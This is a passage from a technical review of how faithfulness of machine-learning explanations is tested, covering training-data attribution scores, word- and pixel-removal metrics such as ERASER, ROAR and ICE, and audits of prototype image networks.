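| Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) | 95% | 98% | 99% |
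| IMDB (film reviews) | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon (product reviews, one to five stars) | 78% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 81% | 85% | 89% |
| Covertype (tabular data, seven classes) | 76% | 77% | 83% |

For about one in five Stack Overflow questions, the nearest stored question belongs to a different class from the one the network predicts. A class filter like the one for landmarks would hide these cases.

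Even the high figures don't show that the cited examples determined the label. Card and colleagues report that most inputs need a substantial proportion of the nearest examples before the remaining ones can no longer change the label. If the five nearest examples have a weight of 0.9 each and 10,000 distant ones have 0.01 each, the five hold only 4.5 of 104.5 units of weight, or about 4 percent. They would choose the same label as the full set if the distant majority happened to agree with them, but deleting all five would barely change the output. An explanation could include the cited examples' share of the total weight so that readers can see when this happens.

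This is a reason to be wary of assuming completeness in a benchmark. The benchmark for prototype networks in *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) leaves completeness out, on the grounds that these networks satisfy it by design. That may be true of the full list of comparisons, but not necessarily of the few that a person sees.

### Training again without the example

To test whether an example mattered during training, one could delete it, retrain the network and see whether the output changes. But a single example among thousands usually has a small effect, which is hard to distinguish from the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data produce different outputs because they start from different weights or take the data in a different order.

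*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the randomness between training runs. They trained networks on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40 runs for each half. For the median test image, a single run's randomness contributed 3.4 times as much variance as the choice of half. Deleting one photograph would have a far smaller effect than switching to a different half, so a single retraining would provide almost no information about that effect.

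Researchers therefore delete many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, has become the standard measure. It tests methods that estimate each training example's effect on a particular output. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, each often half the full set, and trains a network several times on each subset. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its estimates for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the outputs of the retrained networks, averaged over many test inputs.

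In a small invented example, four training questions have scores a = 4, b = 2, c = 1 and d = −3.

| Questions used for training | Sum of scores | Average output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6 | 0.9 |
| b and c | 3 | 0.6 |
| a and d | 1 | 0.7 |
| c and d | −2 | 0.3 |

The sums rank the subsets correctly except that the middle two are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. A perfect ranking would give 1, and unrelated scores would give about 0.

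Current methods score well short of 1 on language models. Vary and colleagues report a score of 0.464, close to an earlier published value of 0.468, for GPT-2, a small language model they trained further on Wikipedia text. They used EK-FAC, a way of approximating influence functions. Influence functions use gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the network's weights, to estimate how the loss on a test input would change if a training example were absent. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library for this kind of work, also reproduced earlier results for EK-FAC and two other methods, one of them from 2025, using 400 retrainings.

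Some of the shortfall could come from the randomness of training. Vary and colleagues show that when results are averaged over R runs per subset, the measured correlation equals the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of random variance to the variance between subsets. On CIFAR-10, where λ is 3.43, perfect predictions would score only about 0.77 with five runs per subset and 0.48 with one. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlations differed from it by no more than about 0.02 in their experiments.) For GPT-2, λ is only 0.39, and perfect predictions would score about 0.96 with five runs, so most of the gap between 0.464 and 1 must have another source.

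One possible cause is the summing of individual scores, which can discard joint effects (*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, 2026). If a training set contains two nearly identical questions, deleting either one alone may change nothing while deleting both changes the answer, and no pair of individual scores can represent that when summed.

Retraining takes so much compute that researchers have looked for substitutes. To calculate the tail-patch score, they train the finished network for one more step on the examples that a method ranks highest, then measure how much the probability of the target text rises. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that this score closely tracks the linear datamodeling score across methods, except for representation similarity, which picks the examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's. Landmarks and voting networks also rely on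 similarity, so the tail-patch score may be least dependable for them.

Even a good datamodeling score would not be conclusive evidence that a cited example drove the decision, because it summarizes thousands of scores, while the explanation shows only one or two examples. A more direct test would be to delete the cited examples, retrain several times, and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of random examples from the same class.

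### Three minimum tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed cheaper tests that any method of citing training examples ought to pass.

The model randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues devised for heat maps in 2018, compares two rankings of all the training examples by their relevance to an input, one computed with the trained weights and the other with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the method's results barely depend on what the network learned. The identical class test requires the top-ranked example to belong to the class that the network predicted. For the identical subclass test, researchers randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train a network on those. The top-ranked example should still come from the input's original class, even though that label wasn't used in training.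 With ten classes of equal size, a randomly cited example would pass either class test about 10 percent of the time, according to the formula in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024).

Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 methods of scoring relevance on six datasets. One dataset was TREC, the question collection that Croce and colleagues used under the name UIUC. These are six of the 14 methods, with their average pass rates on the class tests.

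| How the method scores a training example | Ranking depends on the trained weights | Same class | Same hidden subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | No | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Dot product in the last hidden layer | Not on every dataset | 58% | 28% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70% | 40% |
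| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only method that did well on all three tests. They trace the failure of the influence function and the dot products to a few training examples with very large vectors. A dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so an example of length 20 with a cosine of 0.1 scores higher than one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. As a result, the same few examples rank highest for many unrelated inputs. Cosine similarity avoids this because it divides out the lengths.

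Whether cancelling the gradient lengths is an improvement depends on what the explanation is for. Cancelling them makes the citations look better but may discard information about influence. A training example with a very large gradient changes the weights a lot and may have affected many predictions, so citing a truck as the reason for "cat" could be an accurate report of what happened in training, even though it looks absurd.

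Hanawa and colleagues say that the two class tests concern plausibility. They argue that people who read "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will stop trusting even an accurate network. They also had to check that their networks distinguished the hidden subclasses, since otherwise every explanation would fail.

Their own results show that the class tests are weak evidence of faithfulness. Cosine similarity of the raw inputs doesn't use the network, yet it finds the right subclass 62 percent of the time, about as often as similarity in the last hidden layer. Gradients get a near-perfect class score partly because a training example's gradient depends on its label. In a simple linear classifier, this makes the gradients of two examples with the same label more likely to have a positive similarity.

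The randomization test concerns faithfulness, but it is easy to pass, even for a method that explains nothing. For example, a method that shuffled the training examples using the network's weights as the random seed would pass, because it would produce unrelated rankings for two different sets of weights.

### Which tests landmark explanations have faced

Landmark explanations pass the identical class test automatically because of the class filter. Croce and colleagues reported no randomization, subclass or retraining test.

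The randomization test would take little compute, and its result is hard to predict. In a network without hidden layers, a landmark's relevance is its similarity to the input multiplied by a number that depends on the weights, so a very similar landmark can get a large relevance even from random weights. Besides comparing the full rankings, it would be useful to count how often the landmark that survives the class filter stays the same.

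A subclass test needs no new labels, because the question collection already has finer ones that separate dates from other kinds of number. For "What year did Oklahoma become a state?", the analogy with the question about the year *Jaws* came out would pass, and the one with the question about the population of Mozambique would fail. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) applied such a test to an image network that explains itself. They trained it on broad classes and checked whether the training images it retrieved matched the input's withheld subclass. Averaged over five datasets, its score was about double that of an earlier prototype network. This is good evidence that the citations are relevant to the input, though comparing raw pixels can also find some relevant images.

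Retraining could omit the California question from the training data but keep it on the list of landmarks, so that the change in output measures its effect on the weights. Removing it from the list as well would take away one of the network's inputs, and the result would mix the question's effect on training with its effect as a landmark.

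## What does removing the cited evidence show?

Retraining a network without one of its training examples shows how that example affected it. When an explanation cites part of the input, a quicker test is to delete that part, run the same network again and compare the outputs. Suppose a network marks a film review as negative and cites the words "plot is dull". If the prediction depended on those words, the probability of "negative" should fall when they are deleted. If they were enough for the prediction, the probability should stay high when the network receives only those words.

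### Turning the change in output into a score

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built on earlier work to turn these two expectations into formulas that researchers still use. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the whole input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the words do suffice. If the probability is 0.9 for the whole review, 0.3 without "plot is dull" and 0.8 for those three words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1.

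The two scores diverge when the input contains the same evidence twice. For example, a classifier might give "negative" a score of 0.9 if a review contains either "dull" or "tedious", and 0.1 otherwise. For a review containing both words, the scores are as follows.

| Cited words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0 | 0 |
| "dull" and "tedious" | 0 | 0.8 |
| "film" | 0.8 | 0 |
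| The entire review | 0 | 0.8 |

Citing "dull" alone gets the best possible sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero. The word is enough for the prediction, but a reader who expects the prediction to change without it would be wrong. A comprehensiveness of zero therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the cited word. Comprehensiveness can also be high when the cited word isn't enough for the prediction. If the classifier needed both words to reach 0.9, citing only one would give a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the same as citing both.

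As the last row shows, a rationale that cites the whole input gets perfect scores but explains nothing, so a fair comparison has to use rationales of equal length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use a similar procedure for images in *RISE*. They remove pixels from most to least important and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The area under this deletion curve should be small. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the image is removed, the area is 0.25. A worse ordering that gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 has an area of about 0.63. For the insertion curve, they start from a blurred image and restore the most important pixels first, so the area should be large.

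When Petsiuk and colleagues add regions to an image, they start from a blurred copy, because a region added to a plain background can create false evidence. An oval region, for instance, may lead the classifier to predict "balloon". When they delete regions, they replace them with a constant color, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order:

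infidelity = average of (I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here f is the network's output, φ is the list of attributions, and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The product I · φ is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and the bracketed term is the actual drop. A lower score is better because it means the two are closer.

In the example with two redundant words, suppose the perturbation I removes "dull", "tedious" or both, with equal probability. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.8. Attributions of 0.4 for each word predict drops of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so the infidelity is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or about 0.11. The best possible attributions, about 0.27 each, still give an infidelity of 0.07, because two attributions can't both be zero and add up to 0.8.

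The choice of I also affects which method looks best. Yeh and colleagues prove that plain gradients minimize infidelity when I is a tiny change to one feature. When I removes a whole feature, occlusion does best. Occlusion scores each feature by how much the model's output drops when that feature is removed.

### Networks that predict from their own selections

A rationale model has the sufficiency test built into its design. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced the usual arrangement, in which a generator reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and an encoder predicts the label from those words alone. The two parts are trained together, with a penalty for long selections and no labels showing which words are correct.

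The encoder never receives the other words, so they can't affect its prediction directly. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as "inherently faithful" and give them no faithfulness score. But the generator reads the whole text, and its choice of words could signal the label to the encoder.

The design doesn't guarantee comprehensiveness either. A generator trained to select few words might select only "dull" from the review with two redundant words. If someone deletes "dull" and runs the whole model again, the generator can select "tedious" instead, and the prediction stays the same.

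### ERASER and its successors

ERASER was meant to get researchers to test rationales on the same data. It combines seven existing datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. The texts include film reviews, claims to check against Wikipedia, reports of medical trials, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. Average text length varies by dataset, from 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 4,761. DeYoung and colleagues could compare annotators on six of the datasets, and agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

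ERASER scores agreement with people separately from faithfulness. Suppose a person marks four words and the network selects three, including two that the person marked. The overlap is two of the five words that either chose, or 0.4, which is below the 0.5 that ERASER requires for a match. Token F1, a more lenient score, is the harmonic mean of the share of the network's words that the person marked (2/3) and the share of the person's words that the network selected (2/4), which is 0.57.

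DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews show why the separation matters. All four rows below explain the same network.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed most with people, and LIME did best on both faithfulness scores. LIME runs the network on many copies of the input with words missing and fits a simple formula to the outputs, so it has an advantage in a test that also removes words. On the sentence pairs, LIME came first in all three columns, while attention had worse sufficiency than random scores (0.583 against 0.487).

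The two faithfulness scores are still used, although the networks in these experiments are now obsolete. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to check how removing attention layers from language models affects explanations, and *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) applies them to the evidence that language models cite in different languages. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) evaluates a newer rationale model with a combined score, which adds two measures of agreement with people to comprehensiveness and subtracts sufficiency. A model can therefore make up for unfaithful rationales by choosing words that agree better with people's choices.

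Comparing raw scores between networks is also risky. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest scores an explanation can reach depend on the network. If a network reacts strongly to any missing word, even a poor explanation can get a high comprehensiveness score.

### Missing evidence or a strange input

The main objection to all of these scores is that an input with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data. The output may change because the evidence is gone, or because the network was not trained on gray patches and broken sentences.

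*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the second effect can be. The paper's image classifier was 76.7 percent accurate on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant color reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed for classification was still in the remaining pixels, but the original network couldn't use it.

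Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the drop is still a fact about the original network. For a given trained network, they say, the cause of the change is unambiguous because only the input changed. But they object that the size of the drop depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

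One example is a network that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token. Because the mask never appeared in the training data, the network's output for it comes mostly from the network's random starting weights and training settings. Every importance score for this network compares its output for a word with that arbitrary output.

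The removal method also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five different ways and recorded the network's accuracy. On short film reviews, replacing words with zeros made one network up to 10 points less accurate than replacing them with the mask token did.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues answer the objection with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". A researcher removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the method found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly even though they were trained on altered images. Three common methods, including plain gradients, did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

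ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the explanation. The new network can learn to use evidence that the original did not use, which is a particular problem when evidence is redundant. If an explanation correctly cites "dull", a network retrained without that word can use "tedious" instead and lose no accuracy. For networks that select their own inputs, such as rationale models, Hooker and colleagues advise masking the unselected inputs before retraining so that the new network can't use them.

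Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each setting. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is still shaped like a bird. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces this leak and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99 percent.

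Both tests nevertheless favor heat maps that highlight solid patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. With a blurred map, the removed pixels form solid patches, which are harder to fill in from their surroundings. On bird photographs from CUB-200, accuracy after retraining was 71 percent when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28 percent when one random rectangle of the same total area was removed.

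### Training on random gaps

Another reply is to train the network on inputs with random parts missing, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. This lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Unlike ROAR, this method lets researchers test explanations of individual predictions from the network that people will use.

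The extra training changed how some explanation methods ranked against each other. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME had a sufficiency of 20.0 points for ordinary networks, while Anchors, a method that looks for words that almost guarantee the prediction, had 11.9 (lower is better). For networks trained with gaps, LIME did better, with 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0. The explanations may really have changed in quality, since the networks are different, but the result fits Hase and colleagues' view that strange inputs had distorted the original scores.

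A designer of an interpretable neural model can include such training from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes it part of the definition of faithfulness. Attributions must predict the effects of removals, and the network must have been trained on removals of that kind.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) takes an existing network and fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked inputs. It then removes only a random portion of the cited evidence, and never more of the input than was masked in fine-tuning. Suppose an explanation cites 40 words of a 100-word review and the test would normally remove half of them. If fine-tuning masked at most 10% of the words, the test removes 10 of the cited words instead of 20. The same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

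Zheng and colleagues checked the tests by making six versions of a reasonable explanation with increasing amounts of noise, then seeing whether each test ranked them from least to most noisy. With one type of heat map on small photographs, ROAR ranked them almost exactly backwards (a correlation of 0.99, where −1 is perfect). Ordinary removal was also close to backwards, at 0.81, while F-Fidelity did better, at −0.60. On short film reviews, ordinary removal already ranked the versions perfectly, so fine-tuning could not improve on it.

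The noise experiment shows that F-Fidelity can detect obvious damage to an explanation. It doesn't show that the test can distinguish between two good explanations. Also, a fine-tuned copy of the model may rely on different evidence from the original.

### Comparing the cited words with random ones

Another response, which takes less computation, is to leave the network unchanged and remove other evidence for comparison. If deleting random words causes the same drop as deleting the cited ones, the drop is no evidence for the explanation. In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) removed pixels from the most to the least important and found an average drop of 0.63 for Grad-CAM, a popular kind of heat map, and 0.60 for random scores. To cancel the part of the drop that any removal causes, they also measured the difference between the drops from removing the most important pixels first and removing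 the least important first. This difference was 0.42 for Grad-CAM and 0.01 for random scores.

DeYoung and colleagues had already printed random scores beside the others. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. Their test keeps the 20 percent of words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

score retained = (score with only the cited words − score for an empty input) / (score for the full input − score for an empty input)

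In one example, a network gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty input. With only the cited words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, so they retain 0.22 of the 0.28 increase, or 79 percent. The test repeats this for 50 random sets with the same number of words. If the cited words retain more of the increase than 46 of these sets do, their win rate is 92 percent.

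ICE also removes the other words in two ways, by deleting them and by retrieval infill, which replaces them with words from other texts after filtering out those that indicate a label. Basu and Chakraborty applied both to seven fairly small language models on four English datasets, with explanations from attention and from gradients.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method had win rates below 50 percent, meaning the cited words did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. In several examples, the gradient ranked "a" at the start of a sentence above adjectives such as "gorgeous", and random sets often did better just by including an adjective. Six of the 18 win rates were within three points of 50, so some of these may be no worse than chance. The clearest failures had far lower win rates, such as 29.5 percent for GPT-2's gradients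 on sentence pairs.

Changing how the evidence was removed could reverse the conclusion. For Llama 3.2's attention on sentence pairs, the win rate was 86 percent with deletion and 43 percent with infill. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71 percent with deletion to 92 percent with infill. Changing the method moved five of the 28 combinations that used attention across the 55 percent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as uncertainty about the explanation.

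Random comparisons require about fifty times as much computation, but testing one model on one dataset takes only about 15 minutes on one graphics card. Choosing a fair random set is harder. Song and colleagues' rectangles show that equal size isn't enough, since a heat map made of solid patches could score better than scattered random pixels without containing any information about the network.

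A similar problem arises with text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares each of several forms of highlighting with random highlights of the same form, on a different scale from ERASER's.

| Form of explanation | Comprehensiveness | Random highlights of the same form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 3.81 | 2.56 | 1.25 |
| Interacting words | 4.73 | 3.88 | 0.85 |
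| Interacting phrases | 4.82 | 4.19 | 0.63 |

Phrases have the highest raw score but the smallest advantage over random highlights. Comparing them with random single words would have made the cited phrases look much better than they are. On sufficiency, phrases have the largest advantage over random highlights.

For rationale models, comparing the generator's selection with a random one could unfairly favor the generator. The encoder trains only on words that the generator selects, so the generator's selection could score better just because it is a more familiar input. Training the encoder on some random selections as well would make the comparison fairer, but could reduce the encoder's accuracy.

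Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that match people's choices are more faithful. For three of the models, they compared each explanation's win rate with its overlap with the words that people had marked in the sentence pairs. The correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have detected a strong relationship but might have missed one below about 0.14. For these models and methods, agreement with people can't replace a test of faithfulness, and adding the two scores together hides which of them is high.

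## Do prototype networks use the image parts they point to?

When a rationale model selects three words, its encoder receives only those words. A prototype network also points to small parts of its input, such as a sparrow's head, but it computes every score from the whole photograph. Information about the tail or the branch under the bird can therefore affect the score for the head.

### From a photograph to a class score

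ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network, which turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map. The map is a 7 by 7 grid, and each location holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 bird species.

The network measures the distance d between every location and every prototype, and converts it into a similarity score:

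similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is zero. The clay-colored sparrow's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 against the two head prototypes correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. A species' total score is a weighted sum of these highest scores over all the prototypes. In training, a species' own prototypes start with a weight of 1 and all the others with −0.5, and a later step pushes the negative weights toward zero. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against that species' head prototype and 4.392 against its wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.891 points to the woodpecker's total score.

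A prototype starts as a list of numbers learned in training. To make it visible, Chen and colleagues replace it with the nearest list from a training photograph of the same species. To choose which pixels to display, they enlarge the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels. These number about 2,500, enough to fill a 50 by 50 square if they all lie together. The same procedure marks the matching part of a new photograph.

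*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) explains that later designs mostly keep this framework. Any weakness in the steps above is therefore likely to affect those designs too.

### What the comparison takes for granted

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these networks, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions use only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on assumptions that it does not enforce.

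A prototype network's explanation assumes that the numbers at a grid location describe what is in that part of the photograph. But each layer of the image network combines neighboring values, so after many layers a single location can depend on the entire picture. The drawing step also assumes that the upper-right location of the grid corresponds to the upper-right pixels. Finally, "looks like" suggests a likeness that a person could see, while the network only computes a distance between two lists of numbers.

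In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image parts that the network places close to a prototype also look like it. They changed some pixels in correctly classified bird photographs by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which people cannot notice. They chose the changes so that a prototype would match a different place. In one example, the network matched a head prototype to the bird's head before the change and to its stomach afterward. The second match had a higher score, and the network still classified the species correctly.

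Specially designed noise can fool most neural networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues themselves call this result "not overly surprising". Their second experiment needs no attacker, only a difference in image compression that could easily arise by accident if the pictures came from different sources. They compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, left the other 100 species unchanged, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. When they gave the network an uncompressed test photograph of one of the compressed species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions look nearly the same to a person.

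The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a sign of the species. Its explanation would still show a bird's head next to a prototype head, and a viewer would assume that the plumage mattered. The display could not reveal the real reason, because the traces are invisible and lie inside the highlighted patch. Training on noisy and altered images makes the scores more robust, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy.

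### Patches drawn in the wrong place

The drawing step was a separate source of error. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) studied this step in ProtoPNet and in ProtoTree, a related network that sends each photograph down a decision tree with a prototype at each fork. They compared the enlarged similarity grid with two post-hoc methods that trace a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) adapts the layer-wise method that Croce and colleagues used for landmarks.

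Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 2 percent of each test photograph, starting with the pixels that a method ranked highest, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. The table gives the average amount remaining over these deletions, so lower is better.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoPNet, birds cropped to the body | 71% | 66% | 61% |
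| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% |

Deleting the pixels that ProtoTree's explanation displays hardly affects the score. The error in drawing the explanation also makes the network look worse than it is. According to the enlarged grid, 52 percent of ProtoTree's matches on test photographs lie almost entirely on the background, compared with only 0.5 percent according to PRP. A user might discard a sound network because its explanations seem to compare tree branches. For ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, the figure is 8.8 percent with the enlarged grid and 8.0 percent with PRP, so the drawing step accounts for few of its background matches.

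Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that at least four other prototype networks share ProtoPNet's code, including the drawing step. That step is easy to replace, but the replacement is a post-hoc attribution method, which prototype networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

Better methods of drawing the image part also don't settle whether pixels outside it affect the similarity score. In one version of ProtoPNet, deleting less than 2 percent of the pixels removed over 80 percent of the score, which Xu-Darme and colleagues take as a sign that the score depends on a small area. The result does show that those pixels are necessary for a high score, but the rest of the bird might be necessary too, just as a classifier that requires both "dull" and "tedious" fails when either word is missing.

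### Encoding each part alone

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark of "spatial misalignment" by Sacha and colleagues, which showed that altering only pixels outside the displayed region can change a prototype's score. The paper's own audit goes further and removes everything outside the region.

The audit concerns vision transformers, which have become widely used in image recognition since ProtoPNet appeared. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called self-attention updates each token with information from all the others, so after a few layers the token for a wing may also hold information about the head.

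Tomczyk and colleagues encoded each part in isolation by deleting the tokens of all other squares and running the network on what remained. They did this for each region that an explanation cited, then combined the results with the network's usual decision rule. If the evidence came from the cited regions, accuracy should not fall much. They also retrained the last layers of each network on isolated parts to see how much accuracy the design could recover. These are the results on CUB.

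| Network | Original accuracy | Parts in isolation | In isolation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, transformer version | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The first three networks compare small regions with prototypes. The ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer versions lose 40 and 48 points, and ProtoViT loses 82, which leaves it close to guessing. The next two networks divide the bird into a few larger parts and lose 33 points each. Sum-of-Parts, which already encodes groups of squares separately, loses only 5.

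As with deleted words, a network may fail on isolated parts because it has never been trained on them. Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls. Passing the whole photograph through their procedure as a single region reproduced the original accuracy almost exactly for four of the five networks they checked, so the procedure does little harm. Merging a network's regions into fewer, larger ones gradually restored accuracy. But dividing the same squares into compact chunks unrelated to the explanation caused a similar loss. For Zhu and colleagues' network, accuracy was 64 percent with five arbitrary chunks and 57 percent with its own five parts. This suggests that part of the drop comes from breaking up the picture, however it is divided. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore warn against reading the drop as the share of the decision that depends on the rest of the image.

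The difference between the networks is clearer after retraining. PDiscoFormer recovers 29 of the 33 points of accuracy it lost, so its isolated parts contain nearly enough information to identify the bird, even if the original network did not rely on them alone. ProtoViT's regions do not contain enough information. They cover only 16 percent of the photograph on average, and the network's accuracy is 22 percent even when it receives all of them together.

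### Measuring the leak in pixels

The audit's second half leaves the network intact and edits the photograph. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that the network reports for part n of photograph x. Let xₙ be the photograph with every other part painted over, and x₋ₙ the photograph with only part n painted over. Then

cross-part conflation = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

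Both sums run over the parts, and lower is better for both. Suppose a network gives a bird's head 4 points and its wing 2. With the wing painted over, the head gets 3 points and the missing wing still gets 1.5. With the head painted over, the wing gets 1 point and the missing head still gets 3. Painting over each part changed the other part's evidence by 1 point, so conflation is 2/6, or 33 percent. The missing parts kept 4.5 of their 6 points, so retained evidence is 75 percent.

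Tomczyk and colleagues give examples of existing networks that still assign an image part 75 to 95 percent of its original evidence after a plain color replaces the part. Across 200 CUB photographs, the five part-based and prototype networks retained an average of 66 to 86 percent of the evidence. Conflation ranged from 10 percent for ProtoViT to 49 percent for ProtoPNet.

ProtoViT's conflation of 10 percent is probably low because its regions are small. Painting over the other regions leaves more than four fifths of the photograph untouched, including much of the bird. Sum-of-Parts has an even lower conflation of 2 percent, but its groups of squares overlap almost completely, so painting over the other groups also removes very little.

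Retained evidence has a different weakness: it includes any points the network gives to every patch. If a network gave 8 points to any patch, even a blank one, and 10 points to a matching wing, it would retain 80 percent without any leak from the rest of the image. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the retained evidence must come from such a leak, but it could also come from a constant like this, which their formula doesn't separate out. Subtracting the score for a blank photograph, as Basu and Chakraborty did with an empty text, would help.

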